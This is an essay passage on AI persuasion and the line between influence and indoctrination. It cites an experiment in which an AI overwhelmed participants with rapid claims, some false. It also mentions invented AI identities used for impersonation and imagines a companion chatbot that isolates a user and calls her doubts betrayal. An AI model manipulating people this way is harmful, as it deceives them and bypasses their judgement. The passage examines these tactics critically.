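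Disclosing that an AI is involved works better against impersonation than against argument. The invented identities would have been useless if each account had been labeled as the same AI agent. But earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that messages labeled as AI-written were no less persuasive. Users might learn more from being told what a system is trying to get them to do and who gains if they do it.

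These defences also help to distinguish ordinary influence from indoctrination, which, by the test adopted earlier, bypasses or disables a person's ability to assess and reject what it instils. The employee who arrived late at Andon's shop was monitored, warned and trained, but the published accounts give no sign that anyone weakened the employee's ability to question the rules. The employee apparently kept arriving late, which does not suggest indoctrination. A workplace AI would come closer to indoctrination if it controlled what staff could learn about their employer and treated complaints as disloyalty.

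The persuasion experiment is a harder case. An AI that makes 37 factual claims in 14 minutes leaves people little time to check any of them. Where the claims were false, the AI manipulated people by bypassing their judgement. But participants could leave, hear other views afterwards and change their minds again, and most of the effect disappeared within months. A companion chatbot that talked to someone every evening, discouraged her from seeing friends and called her doubts about it betrayal could meet the test, even if every fact it told her was true.
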